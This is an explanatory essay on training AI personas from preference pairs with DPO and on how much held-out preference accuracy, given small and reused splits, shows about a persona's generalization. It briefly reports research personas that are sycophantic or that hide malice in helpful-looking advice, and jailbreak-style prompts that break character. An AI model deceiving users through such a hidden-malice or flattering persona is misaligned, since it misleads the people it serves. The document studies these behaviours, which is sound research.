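# Does held-out preference accuracy show that a trained persona generalizes?

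## How a persona is trained from preference pairs and how accuracy is counted

Character training fine-tunes a language model to show a particular manner and set of values without being prompted to. One common method uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one in character (the chosen response) and one not (the rejected response), and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Developers often check the result by counting the held-out pairs (those not used in training) for which the model ranks the chosen response higher.

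Suppose a developer trains a warm but candid assistant on a few hundred such pairs, and the model then ranks 90% of the unseen pairs correctly. Users will argue with the model, paste in long contracts and give it hour-long coding tasks, and few of those conversations will look like the training pairs. The developer wants to know whether the 90% is a reason to expect the assistant to stay warm and candid in them. The answer depends largely on where the pairs come from and what the 90% measures.

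### What a persona is and why developers train one

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers an explanation of why language models have personas. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast range of documents, many of which contain people, such as characters in stories or posters on forums. To predict such text well, the model has to simulate these people. Anthropic calls the simulated characters personas, and a chat assistant is one of them. The user's message is one side of a scripted dialogue, and the model writes the other side as a character called the Assistant. Later training promotes some of the Assistant's responses and suppresses others, which on this account refines a character the model could already simulate rather than building a new one. Anthropic is confident that this explains an important part of how assistants behave, but is less sure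 that it explains everything or that it will stay true as the later stages of training grow longer and more intensive.

A model's persona is the character it shows by default: its manner, traits and apparent values. This definition leaves open what, if anything, lies behind the behaviour. A persona can change a lot while the substance of an answer stays the same. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of one small model and asked each where to buy steroids. All of them declined to help, but in different ways. The original model refused in a single flat sentence. A sarcastic version supposed that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, a caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, and a poetic version described rivers that carve stone by patience.

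A developer can get some of this with a prompt that tells the model how to act. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert distinguishes such prompting from character training, which changes the model's weights to give it a stable base persona. Lambert, who co-wrote *Open Character Training*, adds that the public literature had barely explored character training as of mid-2026, even though the leading companies all rely on it.

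Their reasons vary. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the first use of the technique on the company's Claude 3 models. It presents character training as a matter of alignment more than of product design, because a model's traits determine how it reacts to new and difficult situations and to people with differing values. *A list of research directions in character training*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as a promising way to get good behaviour in scenarios that training never covered. Lambert suspects that the industry cares more about holding users' interest than about safety, but Lambert's lecture slides also argue that as AI systems work on people's behalf for longer stretches without supervision, trust will depend on confidence in what the models are like. All of these reasons except the commercial one depend on how a model behaves in conversations that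 its training pairs don't cover.

### The Open Character Training pipeline

Companies disclose little about how they train character. Maiya and colleagues released their code, data and models, so their pipeline is the easiest to follow step by step.

Training begins with a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously" for the humorous persona. The team wrote eleven constitutions and revised them after testing early models. Eight of the personas mainly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values more. The flourishing persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, the loving persona is gentle and validates feelings, and the misaligned persona hides malice in advice that looks helpful.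 The team trained each persona into three open-weight, instruction-tuned models with fewer than ten billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B), which gave 33 combinations.

Some of the prompts are general instructions from LIMA, an existing dataset. Others relate directly to the constitution. For each statement in it, the team wrote several prompts by hand and used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to generate more.

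Two models then answer every prompt. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, has a system prompt containing the constitution and an instruction to embody the traits but never mention them. The team also begins the teacher's reasoning with a sentence about making the response fit its traits. The teacher's answer becomes the chosen response. The student, the model being trained, answers the same prompt without these instructions, and its answer becomes the rejected response. The team leaves the system prompt and the teacher's reasoning out of the training data, so each example contains only a user's message and two replies. The student is therefore trained to reply in character to ordinary messages without being asked to play a role.

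The label in such a pair depends on how the replies were produced, and nobody compares them. The chosen reply differs from the rejected one in at least two ways, because it is in character and a different model wrote it. The blogger mo ran into this problem when replicating the pipeline, as described in the post *Open Character Training* (which has the same title as the paper). mo trained a separate reward model on teacher-versus-student pairs and used it as the target for reinforcement learning of a sycophantic persona. The trained model gave short responses with repetitive openings. When mo changed the set-up to remove those habits, the model developed no sycophancy. mo concluded that the reward model was classifying style and could not evaluate character. This is one person's experiment on one persona with a different training method, but the pairs were of the same kind.

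Each preference pair records a choice but not the reason for it, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. Writing down the principles still leaves room for different choices. When Clifford and colleagues applied the same list of principles in two ways, once with a language model as judge and once by majority vote, the two procedures agreed only 73% of the time.

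Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the student directly on the pairs. The DPO data for each combination of model and persona contain about six million tokens (words or pieces of words). If each pair were a thousand tokens long, that would be about six thousand pairs, compared with the few hundred that the developer in the opening example has.

The stage after DPO uses no preference pairs. The team fine-tunes the student on 12,000 transcripts that it generates in and about its new character. Ten thousand are self-reflections, made up of a thousand responses to each of ten prompts, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself. The other two thousand are self-interactions, in which the student talks to a copy of itself for ten turns. The team gives the two copies complete freedom in half of these conversations and invites them to reflect on themselves in the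 rest. Maiya and colleagues chose ten turns because shorter exchanges often lacked creativity and longer ones tended to become too esoteric to follow. They intend this stage to teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

The main text of *Open Character Training* reports no held-out preference accuracy for any of these models. Maiya and colleagues judged the personas by what the models wrote, including when prompted to drop any role-play, and by which trait the models adopted when offered two.

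Other developers build their pairs differently. In the method Anthropic described in 2024, Claude writes several responses to each message with the traits in view and ranks them by how well they fit its character. Anthropic then trains a separate preference model on the rankings. Because one model writes both responses in each comparison, the preferred one can't be identified by its author. *Thomson* (2026) describes a stage called Constitutional DPO, in which the two responses can be even more alike. For part of the data, experts edited a model's own response to reflect a written constitution, rewriting it outright only where its conclusions or framing had to change. The edited text became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. When the edit is small, the two share most of their words, so the pair isolates the change the expert cared about.

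Some newer pipelines use no preference pairs. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one that first fine-tunes a model on synthetic documents about its constitution, then on answers generated with access to the constitution, and finally applies reinforcement learning with a judge model that checks each answer against the constitution. *A list of research directions in character training* questions whether DPO is the best choice for the first stage of the Maiya pipeline, and notes that other methods have largely replaced it elsewhere in language model training. When developers still train a persona with DPO, the training log automatically includes a preference accuracy.

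### From pairs to a loss

DPO rests on a simple model of choice named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Suppose that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser). The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers the first to the second as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

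The probability that the first response is chosen depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

The older method of training on preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs, so that it assigns higher rewards to chosen responses than to rejected ones. They then train the language model to write responses that earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point:

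$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses generated by the model in training. It is zero when each response has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the model in training gives more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely generate. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

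In 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The problem above has an exact solution, in which the best possible model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the results sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

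where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. That factor is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other inside the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the probabilities of two language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

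Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the training data, and $\theta$ is the weights that training adjusts. The implicit reward of a response, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, is $\beta$ times the log of how many times likelier the response has become since training began. It is positive if the response has become likelier and negative if it has become less likely. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. In a sample log from Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, taken 8% of the way through a run, the loss is 0.684 and the average margin is 0.002.

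The loss falls whenever the margin widens. This can happen when the chosen response becomes likelier, when the rejected one becomes less likely, or even when both become less likely but the rejected one falls faster. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, DPO in practice typically works by suppressing rejected responses rather than promoting chosen ones. The margin also determines how much weight a pair gets in each update. The weight is one half when the margin is zero and shrinks toward zero as the margin grows, so training concentrates on the pairs that still have a small or negative margin.

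A low $\beta$ lets the model move far from the reference model, sometimes too far. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter model began to end its responses by counting upward or repeating itself after DPO with $\beta = 0.05$, and $\beta$ was raised to 0.2 for that run. Maiya and colleagues used 0.1 and added two terms to the loss. The first is a direct KL penalty on each token, for stability. The second rewards a high absolute probability for the chosen response, which counteracts the tendency of both responses' probabilities to fall together.

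Developers usually divide their pairs into splits before training. The model trains on the training split. Developers use a validation split to make decisions such as which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to keep or what value of $\beta$ to use. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, for example, the checkpoint with the best validation loss generally came from the first pass through the data. They use a test split for a single measurement after all the decisions are made. "Held-out" covers both validation and test splits. A developer with only a few hundred pairs may use a single held-out split of a few dozen for both purposes.

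### Three things called accuracy or success

The accuracy in a DPO training log is nearly always reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Hugging Face's library logs it as "rewards/accuracies", while Thinking Machines and the fine-tuning service Together AI call it "accuracy". The 90% that the developer sees in the opening example is almost certainly this metric. Implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed since the start of training, so reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which training made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. It doesn't show whether the chosen response ended up more likely than the rejected one.

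Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This calculation does not use the reference model. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more practical of the two quantities because users get responses drawn from the trained model, not from the ratio between two models, but they do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

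Both of these measures are computed on existing text. A program adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens in each of two finished responses. The third measure, win rate, requires the model to write a response. A person or another language model compares it with a response from another source, and the win rate is how often the judge prefers the model's response. Rafailov and colleagues used win rates to evaluate DPO on summarization and dialogue. Chen and colleagues call human win rates the gold standard, but note that they are expensive and depend on who the judges are, and that model judges are cheaper but have their own biases.

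A win rate also depends on what the judge is asked. Maiya and colleagues used one to measure coherence. On 500 prompts, a judge model chose the more coherent of two responses, given the desired traits, and the team kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the responses swapped places. The fully trained Llama 3.1 8B won 77% of its comparisons with the version trained with DPO alone, which is evidence that the second stage of the pipeline made the responses more coherent. The team used other tests to check whether the responses were more in character.

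### One pair, two verdicts

Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy can differ on the same pair. For example, the models might assign the following log-probabilities to the two responses in a held-out pair, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Reference model | Trained model | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −120 | −122 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Rejected response | −100 | −112 | −12 | −1.2 |

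The implicit reward is the change multiplied by 0.1. The margin is −0.2 − (−1.2) = +1.0, so the chosen response has the higher implicit reward and the pair counts as correct in reward accuracy. The loss on the pair has dropped from 0.693 to 0.313, which looks like success in a training log.

Yet the trained model gives the rejected response a log-probability of −112 and the chosen one −122. The out-of-character response is therefore $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the in-character one, so the pair counts as wrong under ranking accuracy. Before training, the out-of-character response was roughly 485 million times as likely.

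We would expect the Maiya pipeline to produce a starting gap like the one in this example. The student wrote the rejected response, and the reference model is the student before training, so the rejected response is typical of the reference model's output. The chosen response came from a different model playing a role. The reference model will therefore tend to give the rejected response a much higher probability, and DPO starts from that gap.

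Chen and colleagues proved that if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen response by $c$, DPO ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair has fallen to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ or lower. Here $c = 20$ and $\beta c = 2$, so the loss would have to reach 0.127, which corresponds to a margin of 2.0. The pair is halfway to that margin. The threshold differs from pair to pair, so an average loss or margin is not enough to determine how many rankings have flipped.

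The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response tends to have a lower one. If the chosen response had 100 tokens and the rejected one 80, with averages per token of −1.22 and −1.40, the chosen response would rank higher by average but lower by total. Some developers prefer the average, or length-normalized, version. Chen and colleagues report both, but caution that nobody yet knows how to sample responses from length-normalized probabilities, so it is unclear what the normalized ranking means for the text that users get.

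The table also shows that both responses have become less likely. The chosen one has about 14% of its former probability, and the rejected one less than a hundred-thousandth. Probabilities over all possible responses must sum to one, so the probability these two lost has gone to other responses, and the pair doesn't show which. They may be new replies in the same warm and candid voice, or they may equally be replies that share only the teacher's stock phrases. Users will see these other responses, because the model will almost never write either of the two word for word. A log-probability of −112 is a chance of about one in $10^{48}$.

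### From the score to the character

*Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, a small replication, trained five personas into Llama 3.1 8B with a modified version of the Maiya pipeline that ended with DPO. Accuracy in the DPO phase averaged 95.5%. Under jailbreak-style prompts meant to push them out of character, the trained models broke character 35% of the time, compared with 65% for the base model. These results don't contradict each other, since the 95.5% comes from training rather than a held-out split, but nobody could have predicted the 35% from the accuracy alone.

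A developer has to make four inferences to conclude from a held-out score of 90% that a model has a certain character. Any one of them can be wrong even if the other three are right.

1. The score is close to the model's true accuracy on pairs of this kind. The held-out pairs are a sample, possibly a small one, and the developer may already have used them to choose between versions of the model.

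2. Accuracy on such pairs reflects what the model writes. As the worked pair shows, a model can get credit for a pair while the out-of-character response remains far likelier, and the responses that it does write are usually not in the data at all.

3. What the model writes in familiar conversations reflects what it writes in unfamiliar ones, where the topic, length, pressure or task is unlike anything in the training pairs. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes in this sense.

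4. What it writes across those conversations reflects an internalized character, one that has become the model's own default and guides it where no training example applies. The alternative is a style that happens to have spread widely.

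## How far a small, reused held-out split can be trusted

A held-out score estimates the model's true accuracy, which is the share of pairs it would rank correctly if the developer could produce unlimited pairs by the same method. Chance and reuse of the held-out pairs can both make the 90% in the opening example differ from the true accuracy.

### Sampling error

Suppose the 90% comes from 45 correct pairs out of 50. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. The Wilson interval, a good choice for proportions, runs from 79% to 96%. With 450 correct pairs out of 500, it runs from 87% to 92%. Ten times as many pairs make the interval only about three times narrower, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

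With $\hat p$ for the measured accuracy, $n$ for the number of pairs and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Many evaluations use the simpler formula $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which relies on the central limit theorem (the averages of large samples follow a bell curve). For 45 out of 50 this gives 82% to 98%, and both ends are too high. With 47 correct, the top of the range passes 100%. With all 50 correct, the range has no width, which wrongly implies that the model never errs, whereas the Wilson interval starts at 93%.

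Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. At 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which gives almost the same range for 45 out of 50.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the uncertainty of a score into a part that comes from the choice of test questions and a part that comes from variation in the model's answers between attempts. Reward accuracy has only the first part, since the texts in each pair are fixed. A developer can therefore make the score more certain only by adding pairs, not by running the test again.

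### Related pairs

These intervals all assume that the pairs are independent, and persona data seldom are. Say the developer has 200 held-out pairs in ten groups of 20, one group for each trait. A model that has learned candour will get most of the candour pairs right, and a model that hasn't will miss many of them, so the 20 results in a group partly repeat one another. Statisticians describe the overlap with a within-group correlation $\rho$ and correct for it with a quantity called the design effect. For groups of size $m$,

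$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the 200 pairs give about as much information as 30 independent ones. The interval around a score of 90% widens from 85–93% to 74–97%.

Moderate differences in accuracy between traits are enough to produce a within-group correlation of 0.3. For example, a model that ranks 98% of pairs correctly for eight of the traits and 58% for the other two has an average of 90% and a correlation of just under 0.3. Adding more pairs on the same ten traits barely helps, because the effective sample size approaches the number of groups divided by $\rho$ as the groups grow. Even 10,000 pairs on these traits would be equivalent to only about 33 independent ones.

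Miller measured this effect for Anthropic models on public benchmarks. DROP asks several questions about each passage of text, and accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error), a design effect of about nine. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for related items by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases to measure how much the result varies. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Ten groups are few even for these corrections. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small grouped datasets, confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem did not achieve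 their stated coverage, even after the standard adjustment for groups.

Which groups matter depends on what the developer wants to know. If the ten traits make up the whole constitution, a new test set would cover the same ten, so differences between traits would add no uncertainty to the average. But prompts within a trait often form their own groups, as when Maiya and colleagues had a model expand a few handwritten prompts into many. A new test set would start from new handwritten prompts, so the developer should count all prompts that share the same handwritten examples as one group.

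These families cause a different error when a developer splits the pairs at random. A prompt about a landlord who kept a tenant's deposit may land in the training split while a light rewording of it lands in the held-out split. The model can then rank the held-out pair correctly because it trained on nearly the same one, an error called leakage. Suppose 40% of the held-out pairs have a near-duplicate in training, and the model ranks 98% of those correctly but only 80% of the others. Its score is 87%, seven points above its accuracy on new prompts. Related pairs within the held-out split make the score less certain, but leakage raises it, and a confidence interval doesn't account for that. Developers can avoid this by assigning each whole family to one split. Leakage can also occur between datasets, for example when training scenarios closely resemble those in a safety test.

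### Comparing two checkpoints

Developers more often want to compare two checkpoints than to measure how good one is. Suppose checkpoint A ranks 180 of 200 independent pairs correctly and checkpoint B ranks 172. If we treat the two scores as separate measurements, the difference is 4 points with a 95% margin of error of 6.4 points, so the checkpoints could easily be equally good.

But both checkpoints ranked the same pairs, and most were easy for both or hard for both. Only the pairs where they differ help tell them apart. If they differ on just 12 pairs and A is right on ten of those, the margin of error shrinks to about 3.4 points, and A's 4-point lead is unlikely to be luck. If they differ on 40 pairs, with A right on 24 and B on 16, the lead is still 4 points but the margin of error is 6.2. Each checkpoint's total is the same in both cases, so the developer has to keep the result for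 each pair.

Miller gives the general formula:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' results on each question. The more the results agree, the smaller the error in the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller when they combine paired comparisons with averaging over repeated answers. A developer who uses reward accuracy gets the benefit of pairing but has no answers to average.

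### Picking the best of several models

Now suppose the developer trains $k$ models, fixes all of them before looking at any held-out score, and then scores each on the same $n$ pairs. A standard result limits how far any of the scores is likely to be from the truth:

$$P\big(\text{at least one score is off by more than } \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality supplies the factor $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, which bounds the chance that a single model's measured accuracy is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The union bound adds that chance over all $k$ models. With 100 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the error bound is 14 percentage points for one model, 18 for twenty and 24 for two thousand. It grows slowly because $\varepsilon$ depends on the logarithm of $k$.

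On average, the top model's score is still higher than its true accuracy. Suppose twenty models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make their mistakes independently. On 100 pairs, each model's score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the highest of the twenty scores averages about 87%. On 50 pairs, the highest averages about 90%. A developer who kept the best of twenty such models could therefore see the opening example's 90% even though each model's true accuracy was 80%.

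| Held-out pairs | 95% Wilson interval around a single score of 90% | Average best score of 20 independent models, all truly at 80% | Permitted error for 20 models fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79–96% | 90% | 26 points |
| 100 | 83–94% | 87% | 18 points |
| 500 | 87–92% | 83% | 8 points |
| 10,000 | 89–91% | 81% | 2 points |

Twenty checkpoints from one training run are far from independent, because they start from the same model, train on the same pairs and tend to get the same held-out pairs right. Their scores tend to rise and fall together, so chance is unlikely to put one far above the rest. If any two checkpoints are both right or both wrong on 95 of the 100 held-out pairs, choosing the best inflates the top score by about 3 points on average, rather than the 7 expected if they were independent.

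*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that even separately developed models often agree. Among 66 models tested on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, two models agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. At 85% agreement, the gain in our example would be about 5 points. Similarity doesn't reduce ordinary sampling error, though. If the 100 pairs happen to be easy, every checkpoint's score is too high.

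### When earlier scores guide later choices

Developers seldom fix all their models in advance. They look at a held-out score, change $\beta$ or the training data, train again and check the new score. The held-out pairs then influence which models get trained, and the score can gradually lose its validity as an estimate of true accuracy, a problem called adaptive overfitting. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, notes that using the score to choose when to stop training is an instance of the same problem.

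The bound above fails here because Hoeffding's inequality requires the model and the pairs to be independent. Mania and colleagues explain how to repair it by counting every model the developer might have reached. On 100 pairs, a score can take 101 values. If the developer's next model depends on the last score, there are up to 101 possible second models, $101^2$ possible third models, and so on. The union bound must cover them all, since the pairs determine which ones the developer trains. After twenty rounds, the permitted error is 68 points rather than 18, which is too large to be useful. In general, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ rather than $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

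A bound this loose doesn't show that anything has gone wrong in practice. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, built an example in which it does. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes made of random noise and a label set by a coin flip. No classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst then followed a common routine:

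1. Measure how strongly each attribute correlates with the label in each split.
2. Discard any attribute whose correlation is weak in either split or has opposite signs in the two.
3. Keep the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest correlations in the training split.
4. Let those attributes vote on the label.

The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training and held-out splits, although its true accuracy was 50%. The two scores agreed because the analyst had used both splits to choose the attributes, which inflated the held-out score even with 10,000 examples.

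Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, a method that makes a held-out split reusable by limiting what the analyst learns from it. The analyst never sees the held-out data directly. For each new model, the algorithm compares the training and held-out scores. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. The noise keeps any single example from having much effect on the answer. In the experiment, with a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When the team made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

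Thresholdout would be awkward for a persona developer to use. With 100 held-out pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so chance alone would often push the gap between training and held-out accuracy past the threshold. A model can also learn to rank nearly all of its few hundred training pairs correctly while doing worse on new ones. The gap would then exceed the threshold on almost every query, and the budget would soon run out.

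*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions in which entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attack needs no knowledge of the task. The entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. By luck, the kept sets match the hidden labels slightly more than half the time on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. In a simulation with 4,000 leaderboard labels, the attack strongly inflated the score on those labels, while the same answers did no better than chance on 8,000 others. With only 100 labels, 100 random submissions would be enough for an apparent accuracy of about 70%.

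Nobody would train a persona this way, but Mania and colleagues point out that the common practice of selecting the models that score well and combining them resembles this kind of attack.

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Random submissions soon stop producing improvements, so the entrant learns little about the labels. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions under the Ladder, the rankings barely changed.

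The protection is weaker on small samples. The Ladder's bound on error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of examples, so for 100 pairs it is about 22 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a vulnerability in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting on small samples. Hardt later found another attack and proposed a version with added noise, whose bound for 100 pairs is about 16 points by the same calculation.

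### Why large benchmarks have survived reuse

Two large studies in 2019 found that popular benchmarks had mostly kept their value, even though thousands of researchers had tuned models on them. The theory above suggests that so much tuning should have made them useless long ago.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. They took new images from the original sources and repeated the original collection and labelling procedures. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

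The newest models had the smallest drops, whereas adaptive overfitting should have given them the largest, because researchers had tuned them after years of feedback from the old test sets. On CIFAR-10 the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older kind of model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, concludes that the best way to do well on the new test set would have been to keep improving on the old one.

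Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. Accuracy was 2 points above the original when they chose the images that annotators had most consistently matched to the label, and 12 points below it when they imitated the original mix of clear and less clear images. They also caution that they can't rule out a form of adaptive overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

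Their finding matters for persona training even if reuse did little harm, because it shows how hard it is to collect the same kind of data twice. A developer who regenerates preference pairs with a slightly different filter or prompt generator might see a similar shift, so part of the gap between an old score and a new one may come from differences between the old and new pairs.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoids that difficulty by studying Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, used for the scores entrants see, and a private part, used for the final ranking. The paper compares the two scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and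 private scores was within 2 points in either direction. Even a competition with 35,000 submissions showed no large effect from overfitting.

Five of the 34 had larger gaps. In one, the public and private parts were not comparable samples. Of the other four, one had a public set of only 90 examples, two had private sets of 100 and 209, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as cases of adaptive overfitting, in part because small test sets also make scores noisier. They suggest a minimum of about 10,000 examples to guard against adaptive overfitting.

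Overfitting to a reused held-out split does happen in practice. In a competition on detecting the Higgs boson, one team led the public ranking and finished eighth in the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

### Whether the reassurance extends to 50 to 500 pairs

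Large benchmarks stayed reliable despite reuse mainly because of their size, which small preference sets lack. Mania and colleagues calculate that one could test about 257,000 models fixed in advance on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still expect every score to be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. With 500 pairs, the sampling error for a single model is already larger than one point. The Kaggle competitions most similar to a persona developer's situation, with about a hundred examples, were among the exceptions.

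Two other explanations do apply here. Checkpoints from one DPO run are probably more alike than the ImageNet models, which limits how much choosing the best one can inflate held-out accuracy. Recht and colleagues also suggest that ordinary training can reach only a narrow range of models, so researchers could never have submitted the unusual ones that fit a test set by chance. The same limit applies to a developer who varies $\beta$ and the number of training steps.

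Blum and Hardt offer a further explanation: researchers who act only on clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder, even if they have never heard of it. This explanation doesn't cover a developer who keeps whichever checkpoint is ahead by one pair out of 100.

The number of possible answers may matter too. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that overfitting through repeated queries becomes harder as the number of classes grows. ImageNet has a thousand classes, while a preference pair has only two possible outcomes. This difference is probably not decisive, because the Kaggle study found similar results in 40 competitions scored by AUC, a measure for yes-or-no predictions.

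When a developer compares twenty similar checkpoints on 100 independent pairs, reuse probably inflates the best score by a few points. That is less than the sampling error of 6 to 8 points in either direction, and less than the error that related pairs or leakage could add. The inflation grows with the number of rounds and with how different the candidates are.

A small split also makes overfitting hard to detect. *MS MARCO* (2021) compared a search-engine benchmark's public leaderboard, based on 5,793 queries, with a private ranking based on 45. Across repeated resampling, the public leader placed third or fourth on average in the private ranking, but its place varied widely because there were so few private queries. A drop of two or three places could therefore be due to overfitting or to chance.

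### Revising the constitution

A persona developer can use test results to revise the constitution, as well as to choose training settings and checkpoints. Maiya and colleagues revised their constitutions after testing early models, and they recommend one of their measures as a guide to wording. For this measure, a model must adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and reply to an ordinary user's message without revealing which it chose. A judge model then infers the choice from the reply. After 25,000 such replies, a developer can see which traits a constitution encourages or suppresses, adjust its wording and train again.

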